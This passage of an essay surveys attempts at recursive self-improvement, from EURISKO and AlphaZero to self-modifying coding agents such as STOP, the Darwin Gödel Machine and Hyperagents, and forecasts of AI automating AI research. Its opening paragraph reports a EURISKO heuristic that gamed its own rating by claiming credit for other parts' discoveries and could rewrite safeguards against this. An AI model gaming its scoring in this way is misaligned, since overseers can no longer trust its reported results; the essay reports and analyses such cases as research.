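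Some heuristics exploited EURISKO itself. One soon reached almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat finally made a small part of the program impossible for them to change. Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, but EURISKO happened to delete that rule early.

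In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) argue that representation, the form in which a program writes down its ideas, explains both why AM worked and why it was so hard to do the same for heuristics. AM defined each mathematical concept in a few lines of the programming language Lisp, which is close enough to mathematics that small random edits often give something meaningful. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in "a set whose elements are all sets" gives "a list whose elements are all lists", which is also a sensible concept. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, such edits gave meaningful results less and less often.

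Editing heuristics worked much worse from the start. Some heuristics contained more than a page of code, and changing them almost always produced useless rules. Over six years, Lenat's group broke them into many small labeled pieces, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. Edits regularly produced good heuristics only after that change. EURISKO eventually learned to propose new kinds of pieces, about one for every seven heuristics it found. Still, people did most of this redesign, which was crucial to the program's ability to improve its own heuristics.

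Haase (1987) noted in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered AM a success because its behavior was new and interesting, but a "methodological failure" because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to explain it. His criticism matters here because Lenat's explanation fits the history well but rests on the same few programs that suggested it.

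### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a system can get only a little further than its seed. DeepMind gave it the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights, but no human games and no advice on strategy. Its loop has four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. A search procedure uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
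3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's estimates come closer to the search's choices and the actual results.

A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from. Earlier gains therefore help produce later ones, although the search procedure and the training rule never change.

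The loop produced play far beyond that of any human. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as stronger than the other leading programs in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It also calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong, because one design worked for all three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the chess program Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero could search far less because its weights held knowledge learned entirely from its own games.

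This shows that a seed with no knowledge of strategy can become superhuman. A defender of the small-seed view could reasonably ask why the same should not happen in programming or science.

Part of the answer is that those fields mostly lack the perfect evaluator and unlimited practice that AlphaGo Zero also had. Self-play also helps because the program's opponent is always about as good as it is. The program can therefore win games even as a beginner, which gives it the small steps toward mastery that Avida's researchers had to supply by hand.

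AlphaZero's skill was also limited to one game at a time. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that had mastered chess could not play shogi or design a better version of AlphaZero.

### Did the improver improve?

In all these systems, people supplied the space of possible changes, and in most of them they also supplied the score.

| System | What people supplied | What counted as success | What stayed fixed |
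|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Set theory and 243 heuristics | The heuristics' own ratings | The heuristics |
| EURISKO | Concepts, heuristics and a first fleet | Simulated battles and Lenat's judgment | The control code, in practice |
| Tierra | A working copier | Survival | The simulated computer |
| Avida | A working copier | Survival, with nine rewards | The error rates in copying |
| AutoML-Zero | 65 operations and a three-part frame | Accuracy on small tasks | The search procedure |
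| Computational Life | A language and a way to pair programs | Survival | The pairing procedure |
| AlphaZero | The rules and the network's design | Winning | The search and training rule |

Programs became good at copying themselves and exploiting one another when survival was the only test. Abilities that people would call useful appeared only when people had decided what to reward. If von Neumann's threshold is the point where complexity can keep growing without such help, there is no good evidence that any of these programs crossed it.

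These results don't rule out a program improving itself from almost nothing, because most of the experiments were small by current standards. EURISKO, for example, ran on one or a few personal workstations. But the rarity of good programs in AutoML-Zero and the failures in Avida suggest that a bigger search alone would not be enough. The search would also need a space in which good programs are common, or a score that rewards the steps toward them, and building either takes a lot of knowledge.

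EURISKO is the only one of these programs with much evidence that the improver itself got better. In a simulation of evolving animals, the animals made almost no progress through random mutations but improved rapidly once EURISKO's heuristics guided the mutations. A heuristic it had learned from the 1981 fleet, to prefer nearly extreme designs, also helped it design the 1982 fleet under different rules. But about 500 hours of work on set theory and number theory produced 11 valuable heuristics and no powerful ones specific to either field. Lenat also hoped EURISKO would improve the code that controlled the whole process, but its attempts always introduced bugs.

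Lenat's morning reviews make even the successes hard to interpret, because nobody knows how good the heuristics would have become without his help. It may now be possible to find out. Hobbyists found the lost code among Lenat's old Stanford files in November 2023, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*. The program runs again on a modern version of the original Lisp system, according to seveno4, who published a copy of *EURISKO*. Someone could run it for a few hundred hours without anyone removing its mistakes, then compare the old and new heuristics in a swap test like the one Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe.

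## Can an agent built on a language model get better at improving itself?

EURISKO made good edits to its own heuristics only after people had spent years breaking them into small pieces. A language model can edit ordinary code without that preparation, including the code that calls it. Since 2023, researchers have built several self-improvement loops around this ability, and some have run the kind of comparison that nobody ran on EURISKO.

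### STOP

In STOP, the small loop of 2023 in which an improver rewrites itself, the score of an improver I is its average result on a set D of sample tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

The sum runs over the tasks. Each task has a starting program s and a scoring function u, and L is the language model. If an improver turns three starting programs into programs that score 50%, 60% and 70%, its own score is the average, 60%.

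A program that is good at improving other programs may not be good at improving its own code, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that a run can get worse from one round to the next.

In the main task, each string of ten bits has a label that depends on whether a hidden selection of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. While rewriting the improver, the model saw only a template with gaps in place of the task, so it couldn't write a solution to that task into the improver. With GPT-4, average results on new examples rose over the first three rounds.

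An improver that had been through four rounds then beat the seed improver on five tasks that had played no part in its development.

| Task | Seed improver | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two (max-cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit task without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
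| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

This is close to a swap test, because both improvers worked on the same starting programs with the same model, but they may not have used equal resources. The seed improver requests one batch of suggestions, while an improved version typically keeps requesting more until it has used up its allowance. On the main task, a plain improver that simply used its whole allowance scored 64.2%, against about 61% for the seed, so extra calls to the model probably explain some of the gains.

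GPT-4 mostly rewrote the improver as a well-known search method. Most often, it kept several of the best attempts and built on each of them. It also tried genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which accepts some bad changes early on and fewer later. GPT-4 had learned about these methods in training, so the loop largely applied knowledge already in the weights to the scaffold. That can bring a quick improvement, but a frozen model's knowledge is limited.

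GPT-3.5 had much less success, with only 12% of its 25 runs producing an improvement of at least 3%. Some of its ideas, such as replacing bits of text at random on each line, did little damage to a short solution but ruined the longer improver. Some broken improvers returned whatever program they were given, which stopped the loop from making further progress. Mixtral got worse more slowly, because most of its changes were small and harmless. A model can evidently do well at the task and still be bad at rewriting the improver. The seed improver scored slightly higher with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, at 65% against 61%, partly because GPT-4 wrote ambitious programs that ran out of time.

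### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad change can spoil everything that follows. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, avoided this by keeping an archive of agents. Their system starts with a single coding agent, a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It then runs for 80 rounds, each with five steps:

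1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favors agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 test problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and is among the best two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
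5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The design rests on the assumption that getting better at programming also makes an agent better at improving itself, because changing its own code is a programming task.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 problems that the search used, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The smaller gain on the full set is more trustworthy, because picking the best of many agents by their scores on 50 problems favors agents that happen to do well on those 50.

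The successful changes were sensible engineering. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to replace specific text instead of the whole file. It also learned to make several attempts at a problem and ask a model to choose the best. Better models may need less of this help, since they do well on the same benchmark with mini-SWE-agent, which has almost none of these features.

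Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made every change, and gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, and one bad change made later improvements harder to find. The full system ended with higher scores than both controls on both benchmarks. The ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents, similar to how a harmful mutation preceded EQU in Avida.

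The control with the original agent suggests that later agents had become better improvers, but it isn't a swap test, because the two systems soon had different archives and their improvers were no longer working on the same programs. Repeating a run on SWE-bench is also slow and expensive, since each one takes about two weeks and incurs significant model fees.

The new scaffold also helped models that the search had not used, although the gain depended heavily on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of a 200-problem sample and the improved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%.

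Much of the system stayed fixed, including the weights, the tests and the rule for choosing parents. The agents also could not edit the human-written procedure that turned test logs into proposed changes. An agent could therefore get better at carrying out changes without being able to revise how it chose them.

### Letting the improver edit itself

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed that last restriction. Each of their agents is a single program that contains both the part that does the task and the improver, and the improver may edit any of it. The starting program is very simple. It does a task by calling a frozen model once and returning the answer. The improver receives the location of the code and past results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

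An editable improver should matter most outside programming, because an agent that learns to write better poems doesn't also learn to edit its own code. Zhang's team therefore chose two other tasks. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. They ran each system five times, for 100 rounds each time, and reported median scores on new test problems.

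| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the original improver throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The difference between Hyperagents and the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is small enough to be due to chance, but Hyperagents reached a similar level without anyone adapting it to the tasks. On Polyglot, it improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, although nobody had designed it specifically for programming.

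Most of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper decisions may come from learning how to submit an answer. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. There are only two possible decisions, so if both are equally common, guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. The robot task is better evidence, though the starting agent lost points there too because many of its reward functions failed to run. During the search, agents wrote reward functions to make the robot walk forward. In the test, they had to write a new one to make it raise its body as high as possible. Hyperagents usually found a function that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often got stuck with one that made it stand tall.

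To measure the improver separately, Zhang and colleagues introduced a quantity called improvement@k, or imp@k for short:

imp@k = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of the starting agent)

One measure of an improver gives it k attempts to produce better agents, starting from a given agent and its descendants. The improver must stay the same throughout, and a separate set of problems determines which new agent counts as the best. The researchers applied this measure, with k = 50, to the new task of grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They took agents from the earlier runs on papers and robots and carried over the improver, the part that does the task, both or neither.

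| Part carried over from earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| The part that does the task | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| The improver | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The comparison between carrying over the improver and carrying over neither part is nearly a swap test, because the model, the starting program and the number of attempts were the same and only the improver differed. The result is good evidence that the earlier runs had produced a better improver, and that its skill extended beyond papers and robots. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of zero on the same task.

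Unlike BabyAGI, the better improvers kept records of how their agents performed. One had written code that logged every agent's score and calculated whether recent agents were doing better than earlier ones. It also stored notes for later rounds. In one, it wrote that agent 55 had the best accuracy on papers but rejected too many, that agent 64 was more balanced but less accurate, and that a later version should combine the two. When agent 66 then accepted 94% of all papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the improver noted that the previous change had gone too far.

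These gains have the same problem with formatting. The starting agent scored zero at grading mathematics because of the format of its answers, and the original improver failed to fix this in 50 attempts in the median run, so it is a low standard to beat. In another experiment, the researchers started with ProofAutoGrader, a working grader designed by people, and combined it with an improver from an earlier run. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1% after 200 rounds. This gain of 0.04 is real but far smaller than 0.62.

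The advantage also faded when both systems continued to edit their improvers for 200 rounds on the grading task. Agents carried over from earlier runs reached 0.640, and agents that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there is no clear sign that it raised the level the system could eventually reach. The models, tasks and tests were fixed, and Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

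### Improvers that people redesigned

Other researchers have kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's general design and looked for better ways to choose which agent to modify or what to change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the combined results of its family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 problems and its descendants solved 12 of 40, while agent B solved 5 of 10 and its descendants solved 32 of 40. The Darwin Gödel Machine considers each agent's own score, and A's is higher. The Huxley-Gödel Machine compares 18 out of 50 with 37 out of 50 and will usually modify B. It draws a random estimate of each family's success rate and picks the agent with the highest estimate. The estimates vary more for families with few results, so those families still have a chance of being chosen.

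Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept this rule in *Mendel Gödel Machine* but changed the evidence an agent sees when it edits itself. Earlier systems usually show the agent one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it two of its own attempts at different problems, or its own attempt and another agent's at the same problem. Comparing attempts can narrow down the cause of a failure. If an agent fails two problems that each depend on eight parts of the scaffold but share only two, a single fault behind both failures must be in those two parts.

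The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine each had 200 test attempts and 24 edits with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. On 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 68.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised this to 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine to 78.3%, which is three more problems solved. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2%. Without the comparisons between agents, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached only 74.6% on Polyglot. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the starting agent scored 16.7%, the agents that the Mendel Gödel Machine had developed on Polyglot scored 26.7%, and those from the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 13.3%. Liu and colleagues had too few separate runs to measure how much luck contributed.

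These results show that the design of the improver matters a great deal. But people, not the systems, came up with the ideas of judging agents by their descendants and comparing failures, so the gains are not evidence that a loop can find such ideas.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed the test scores from the loop. In each round of their system, ELITE, the model proposes seven changes to the current agent and makes each one in a separate copy. The model then reads the seven versions, decides which changes would work well together, and writes a new agent that combines them. The system checks only that the new agent runs and can use its tools.

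The researchers compared three systems, ELITE and two others, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Unlike ELITE, the other two used scores on 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
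| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

The two systems that had access to their scores improved greatly on the problems used for scoring and hardly at all on others. Results that come only from the problems used in the search may therefore overstate how much an agent has improved in general. The small gains on other problems conflict with the Darwin Gödel Machine's original results, in which an agent developed on SWE-bench doubled its score on Polyglot. One possible reason is that its starting agent in 2025 was so weak that almost any sensible tool would have helped it on any kind of problem. An agent that already solves 64% of the problems has less to gain from general improvements.

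ELITE is consistent with the idea that a loop can reliably improve only what its evaluator can detect. Its evaluator is the model's own judgment of code, which is good because of the model's training. The basic checks matter too. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the average score on the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

Most of ELITE's improvement also came early. In a run that the researchers examined closely, the first successful update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added only 5 points in total, and two of them made the agent worse. One would expect this if the model could already identify most of the useful changes and make them at once.

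A run that started with mini-SWE-agent and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 improved more gradually. The starting agent solved 43 of the 60 problems. It solved 44 after one update, 48 after three, and 50 after six. A better starting scaffold seems to leave fewer quick gains, though a single run on 60 problems is weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

### Training the model as well

All these loops leave the model's weights frozen, so the limit described earlier on what a fixed model can achieve applies to them. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MASS, a loop that also changes the weights. It used one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do the tasks, judge the results and design the workflow.

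At the start of each cycle, the model writes a plan that divides a research task among several copies of itself. The plan sets out what each copy does, what it must report back and when it takes its turn. The model carries out the plan, compares the result with the best so far and revises the plan. After several revisions, it attempts each task 18 times with the best plan and ranks the attempts. The researchers then train the model on the 15 best attempts at each task, but leave the plan out of the training examples so that the model has to learn to work that way without instructions. In the next cycle, the trained model writes, carries out and revises the plans.

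The researchers ran two cycles on eight invented research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, and tested the model on three others. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the loop, judged the results. The model's work beat the original model's in 53.9% of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The model also became a better judge, although the training examples contained no judging. Its verdicts matched the outside judges' 73% of the time at the start, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two.

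Lee and colleagues also tested the model's planning separately from its execution. When the original model carried out its own plans and those of the once-trained model, the trained model's plans won 64% of the time. When both models carried out the same plans, the trained model won 71% of the time. Training had therefore improved both planning and execution, and some of the gain in planning could help the next cycle.

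The gains on public benchmarks were modest. The share of tasks solved on ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, rose from about 29% to 32%. Scores also rose on three other research benchmarks, and the trained model used less text to get them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the score fell slightly, from 37.3% to 35.2%, though the drop may be noise. So far, the loop has improved the model at the kind of work it was trained on but has not clearly improved it at a different kind.

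### Is there a threshold of starting ability?

The contrast between GPT-4 and the weaker models in STOP suggests that language models might have something like von Neumann's critical size. But three models are too few to tell whether the ability to self-improve appears suddenly or gradually. Some GPT-3.5 runs succeeded, which suggests that the odds of success rise gradually.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that a system can keep improving by itself only if it can obtain a sufficiently complete description of itself and simulate how it works. They prove that a program can do both in principle, using the mathematics of programs that print their own source code. They judge that current language models do not meet this condition because they have only partial access to their own workings, but they present this as an assessment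 of current designs, not as a result of their theorem.

Some improvement clearly doesn't require complete self-knowledge. AlphaZero and MASS both changed their weights without being able to read them, and a coding agent can read its entire scaffold without understanding the model inside. Improvement that continues indefinitely might still require complete self-knowledge, but no experiment has tested that.

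If a model must pass some threshold of ability before an agent built on it can start improving itself, today's smaller models have already passed it in programming. The loops in MASS and the Mendel Gödel Machine both made progress, using models with 27 and 35 billion weights. Ren and colleagues also ran ELITE with Qwen-3.7-Plus, which started at an average of 43.8% on the three benchmarks and gained 10.7 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash started at 62.7% and gained 13.4 points, so the weaker model improved a little less, with no sign of a sharp drop.

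A single threshold may be the wrong idea, because a self-improvement loop needs several abilities. The model has to work out why an attempt failed, write a change that fixes the cause, and then use the change well. Liu and colleagues warn that a model can be better at programming but worse at making improvements if it is worse at diagnosing failures. Using a change well is also a separate ability from writing one. The scaffold that their Qwen model developed on SWE-bench Verified raised Qwen's own score by 10 points, but it raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took no part in developing it, by 30 points, from 45% to 75%.

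The scaffold matters too. In Hyperagents, the original improver achieved nothing on mathematics grading when it had to stay fixed. When it could edit itself, the same starting program with the same frozen model reached 0.610 after 200 rounds. Testing the improver alone would have put this program below the threshold, but the whole system was above it. To find a threshold, researchers would have to run the same loop with many models of gradually increasing ability, keeping the scaffold and budget the same. Nobody appears to have done this.

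### Has any run compounded?

Several of these systems got better at improving programs, but showing that these gains compound would require the repeated swap tests that Chen, Zhu and Zheng call for.

MASS comes closest to showing larger gains in a later cycle. After one cycle, the model beat the original in 53.9% of comparisons, and after two, it beat the once-trained model in 60.8%. On the scale used for chess ratings, these are gains of about 27 and 76 points. If that scale fits these results, the twice-trained model should beat the original about 64% of the time, but it did so 70% of the time. Such a mismatch isn't surprising with three test tasks, but it is nearly as large as the apparent acceleration, so the acceleration could also be noise. Even if the acceleration is real, two cycles are too few to establish a pattern.

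Hyperagents has the better swap test, but it compares only the original improver with improvers from earlier runs. To test for compounding, researchers could save the improver every 25 rounds and measure imp@50 for each saved version, using the same starting agent and amount of computation. If the improvement compounded, imp@50 would rise by more from each saved version to the next. The test would need a task with plenty of room for improvement and a starting agent that already answers in the right format, since otherwise one simple fix could account for most of the score.

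The longest runs are still short. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists 15 edits for SICA, another self-modifying coding agent, and 100 rounds for Hyperagents. It also calls for testing successors repeatedly and counting all the resources used. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (2026), Wu, Xu and colleagues find that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but conclude that existing studies do not establish "reliably accelerating self-improvement".

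Compounding may still be possible, even though these experiments haven't shown it. Nearly all of them kept the model fixed, though it is probably the part that matters most, and used tests with a maximum score. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a future Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own training program to produce a new model, but they left this out because training takes so much computation. MASS does train its model, but it adjusts only a small set of added weights, using 119 recorded attempts. Training a new leading model from scratch takes the resources of a large AI company, where AI agents already do part of the research alongside people.

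## Do gains speed up when AI does AI research?

An AI company can train a better model, which a self-rewriting scaffold can't do. The system being improved is the whole laboratory, including its models, researchers, computer chips and data. Agents built on the current model write training code, run experiments and prepare data. The company uses the results to train its next model, and agents built on that model do the next round of work. Because each cycle produces new weights, the loop isn't limited to what one frozen model can achieve.

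Training a leading model can take months, so each cycle is slow, but the laboratory has a lot of AI labor. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If those copies could do all the work of AI research, Good's argument would apply to the laboratory as a whole. The gains could still either grow or shrink from one generation to the next, and Eth and Davidson propose a way to find out which.

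### When research compounds

Eth and Davidson imagine a future in which AI does all AI research and the laboratory gets no more computing power. Further progress must then come from software, by which they mean everything except hardware: training methods, network designs, data and scaffolds. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which speeds up the next discovery. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later improvements take more work.

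The number r shows which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort, counted from the beginning of the field, doubles once. Software counts as twice as good when the same chips can do twice as much research with it. Each doubling of software then takes

2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, for example, each doubling takes about 1.78 times as much work as the last. But the AI researchers now get twice as much done in a month, so the doubling takes only 0.89 times as long. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 12.

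| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| Third | 21.7 | 12 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Fourth | 29.3 | 12 | 8.5 | 3.0 |

When r is above 1, progress keeps speeding up until r falls, as it must when software approaches physical limits. When r is below 1, software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

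An r above 1 doesn't necessarily mean an explosion soon. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, software must double six times, over about four and a half years, before progress is twice as fast as at the start. The starting speed also matters a great deal. If the first doubling takes one month, even an r of 0.7 gives five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, in less than a year.

Researchers can already estimate r from human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, most of them from the research group Epoch AI.

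| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimates are rough. For image recognition, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general divides a typical 28% yearly gain in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which are only indirect measures of research on algorithms.

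Most of these figures also measure only efficiency, which is the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They leave out new abilities and gains from combining several kinds of improvement. Eth and Davidson think each omission could raise r by up to a factor of two, and estimate that r is between 1 and 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more computing power every year during the period the figures cover.

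### Experiments need chips

That correction reflects the most serious objection to a software-only explosion. AI researchers learn mainly by running experiments, which need chips. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Some methods also work only with more computing power than researchers previously had, so growth in computing power may have kept making new discoveries easy to find. That effect would stop if the hardware were fixed.

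Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the computation, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. It can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. With plentiful AI labor, a laboratory could catch design errors before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as the answer is clear. Work on prompts and scaffolds already needs relatively little computation.

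The part of this reply that relies on small experiments works only if their results hold for large models, and they don't always. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a project in which agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A laboratory that had to repeat every finding at full size would save much less than Eth and Davidson hope.

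Training time could also slow the loop, even with unlimited ideas. Eth and Davidson argue that a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If a run takes two months and methods become 30 times as efficient, it could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. Dividing the gains this way would delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as efficiency keeps improving fast enough for both purposes.

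Davidson and Houlden model the same loop in more detail, so they also have to estimate how much research speeds up when full automation arrives, how far software is from its limits, and how much output is lost when many AI researchers work in parallel. None of these is well known. Since the likely range for r lies on both sides of 1, we can't yet tell from the model whether research would compound with fixed hardware. Real laboratories also keep buying chips, which makes acceleration more likely than r alone suggests.

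### What the companies measure

No laboratory runs without human researchers yet, so companies can only measure how much partial automation helps. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

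Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and more code can partly make up for less of other work. Cobb–Douglas, a standard economic formula, then implies that each researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If instead every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, output could at most double even if writing code took no time, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. But researchers would then have no use for more than twice as much code, so an eightfold increase suggests either that the proportions aren't fixed or that much of the new code isn't very useful.

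Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's post suggested that a team may now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Doubling a researcher's output also may not double the laboratory's progress, because the laboratory needs computing power as well as labor.

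Staff estimates are higher but less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. One possible meaning of the claim, described in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The author, who works on AI safety, considers that very unlikely. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

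Anthropic has better evidence from a test that it repeats with every model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the test has a clear score and a fixed goal, and Anthropic warns against treating these speedups as savings in real training.

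Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest a next step. A judge, also a Claude model, preferred the best model's suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 moments, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models are getting better at avoiding some human mistakes but are still far from matching good human judgment.

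OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar results. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Their success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training but failed at 75% of those involving complex code for running models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

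This unevenness limits the overall speed-up through Amdahl's law, the rule Gwern applied to human approval. Suppose research has four equal parts and AI makes three of them ten times as fast. The whole process becomes only about three times as fast, and it can't get more than four times as fast, however quickly AI does those three parts, while people do the last part at the old speed. If AI then makes the last part ten times as fast, the whole process becomes ten times as fast. Progress could therefore speed up modestly for years and then jump, or it could stall because the last part is hard to automate.

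Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck, and staff have more new ideas than they can pursue. The company argues that progress would still accelerate even if models never learned to choose good problems, because most AI research consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible for the next few models. But the argument doesn't show that acceleration would continue indefinitely, because the total speed-up would be limited if people's share of the work stopped shrinking.

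### METR's assessment of Anthropic

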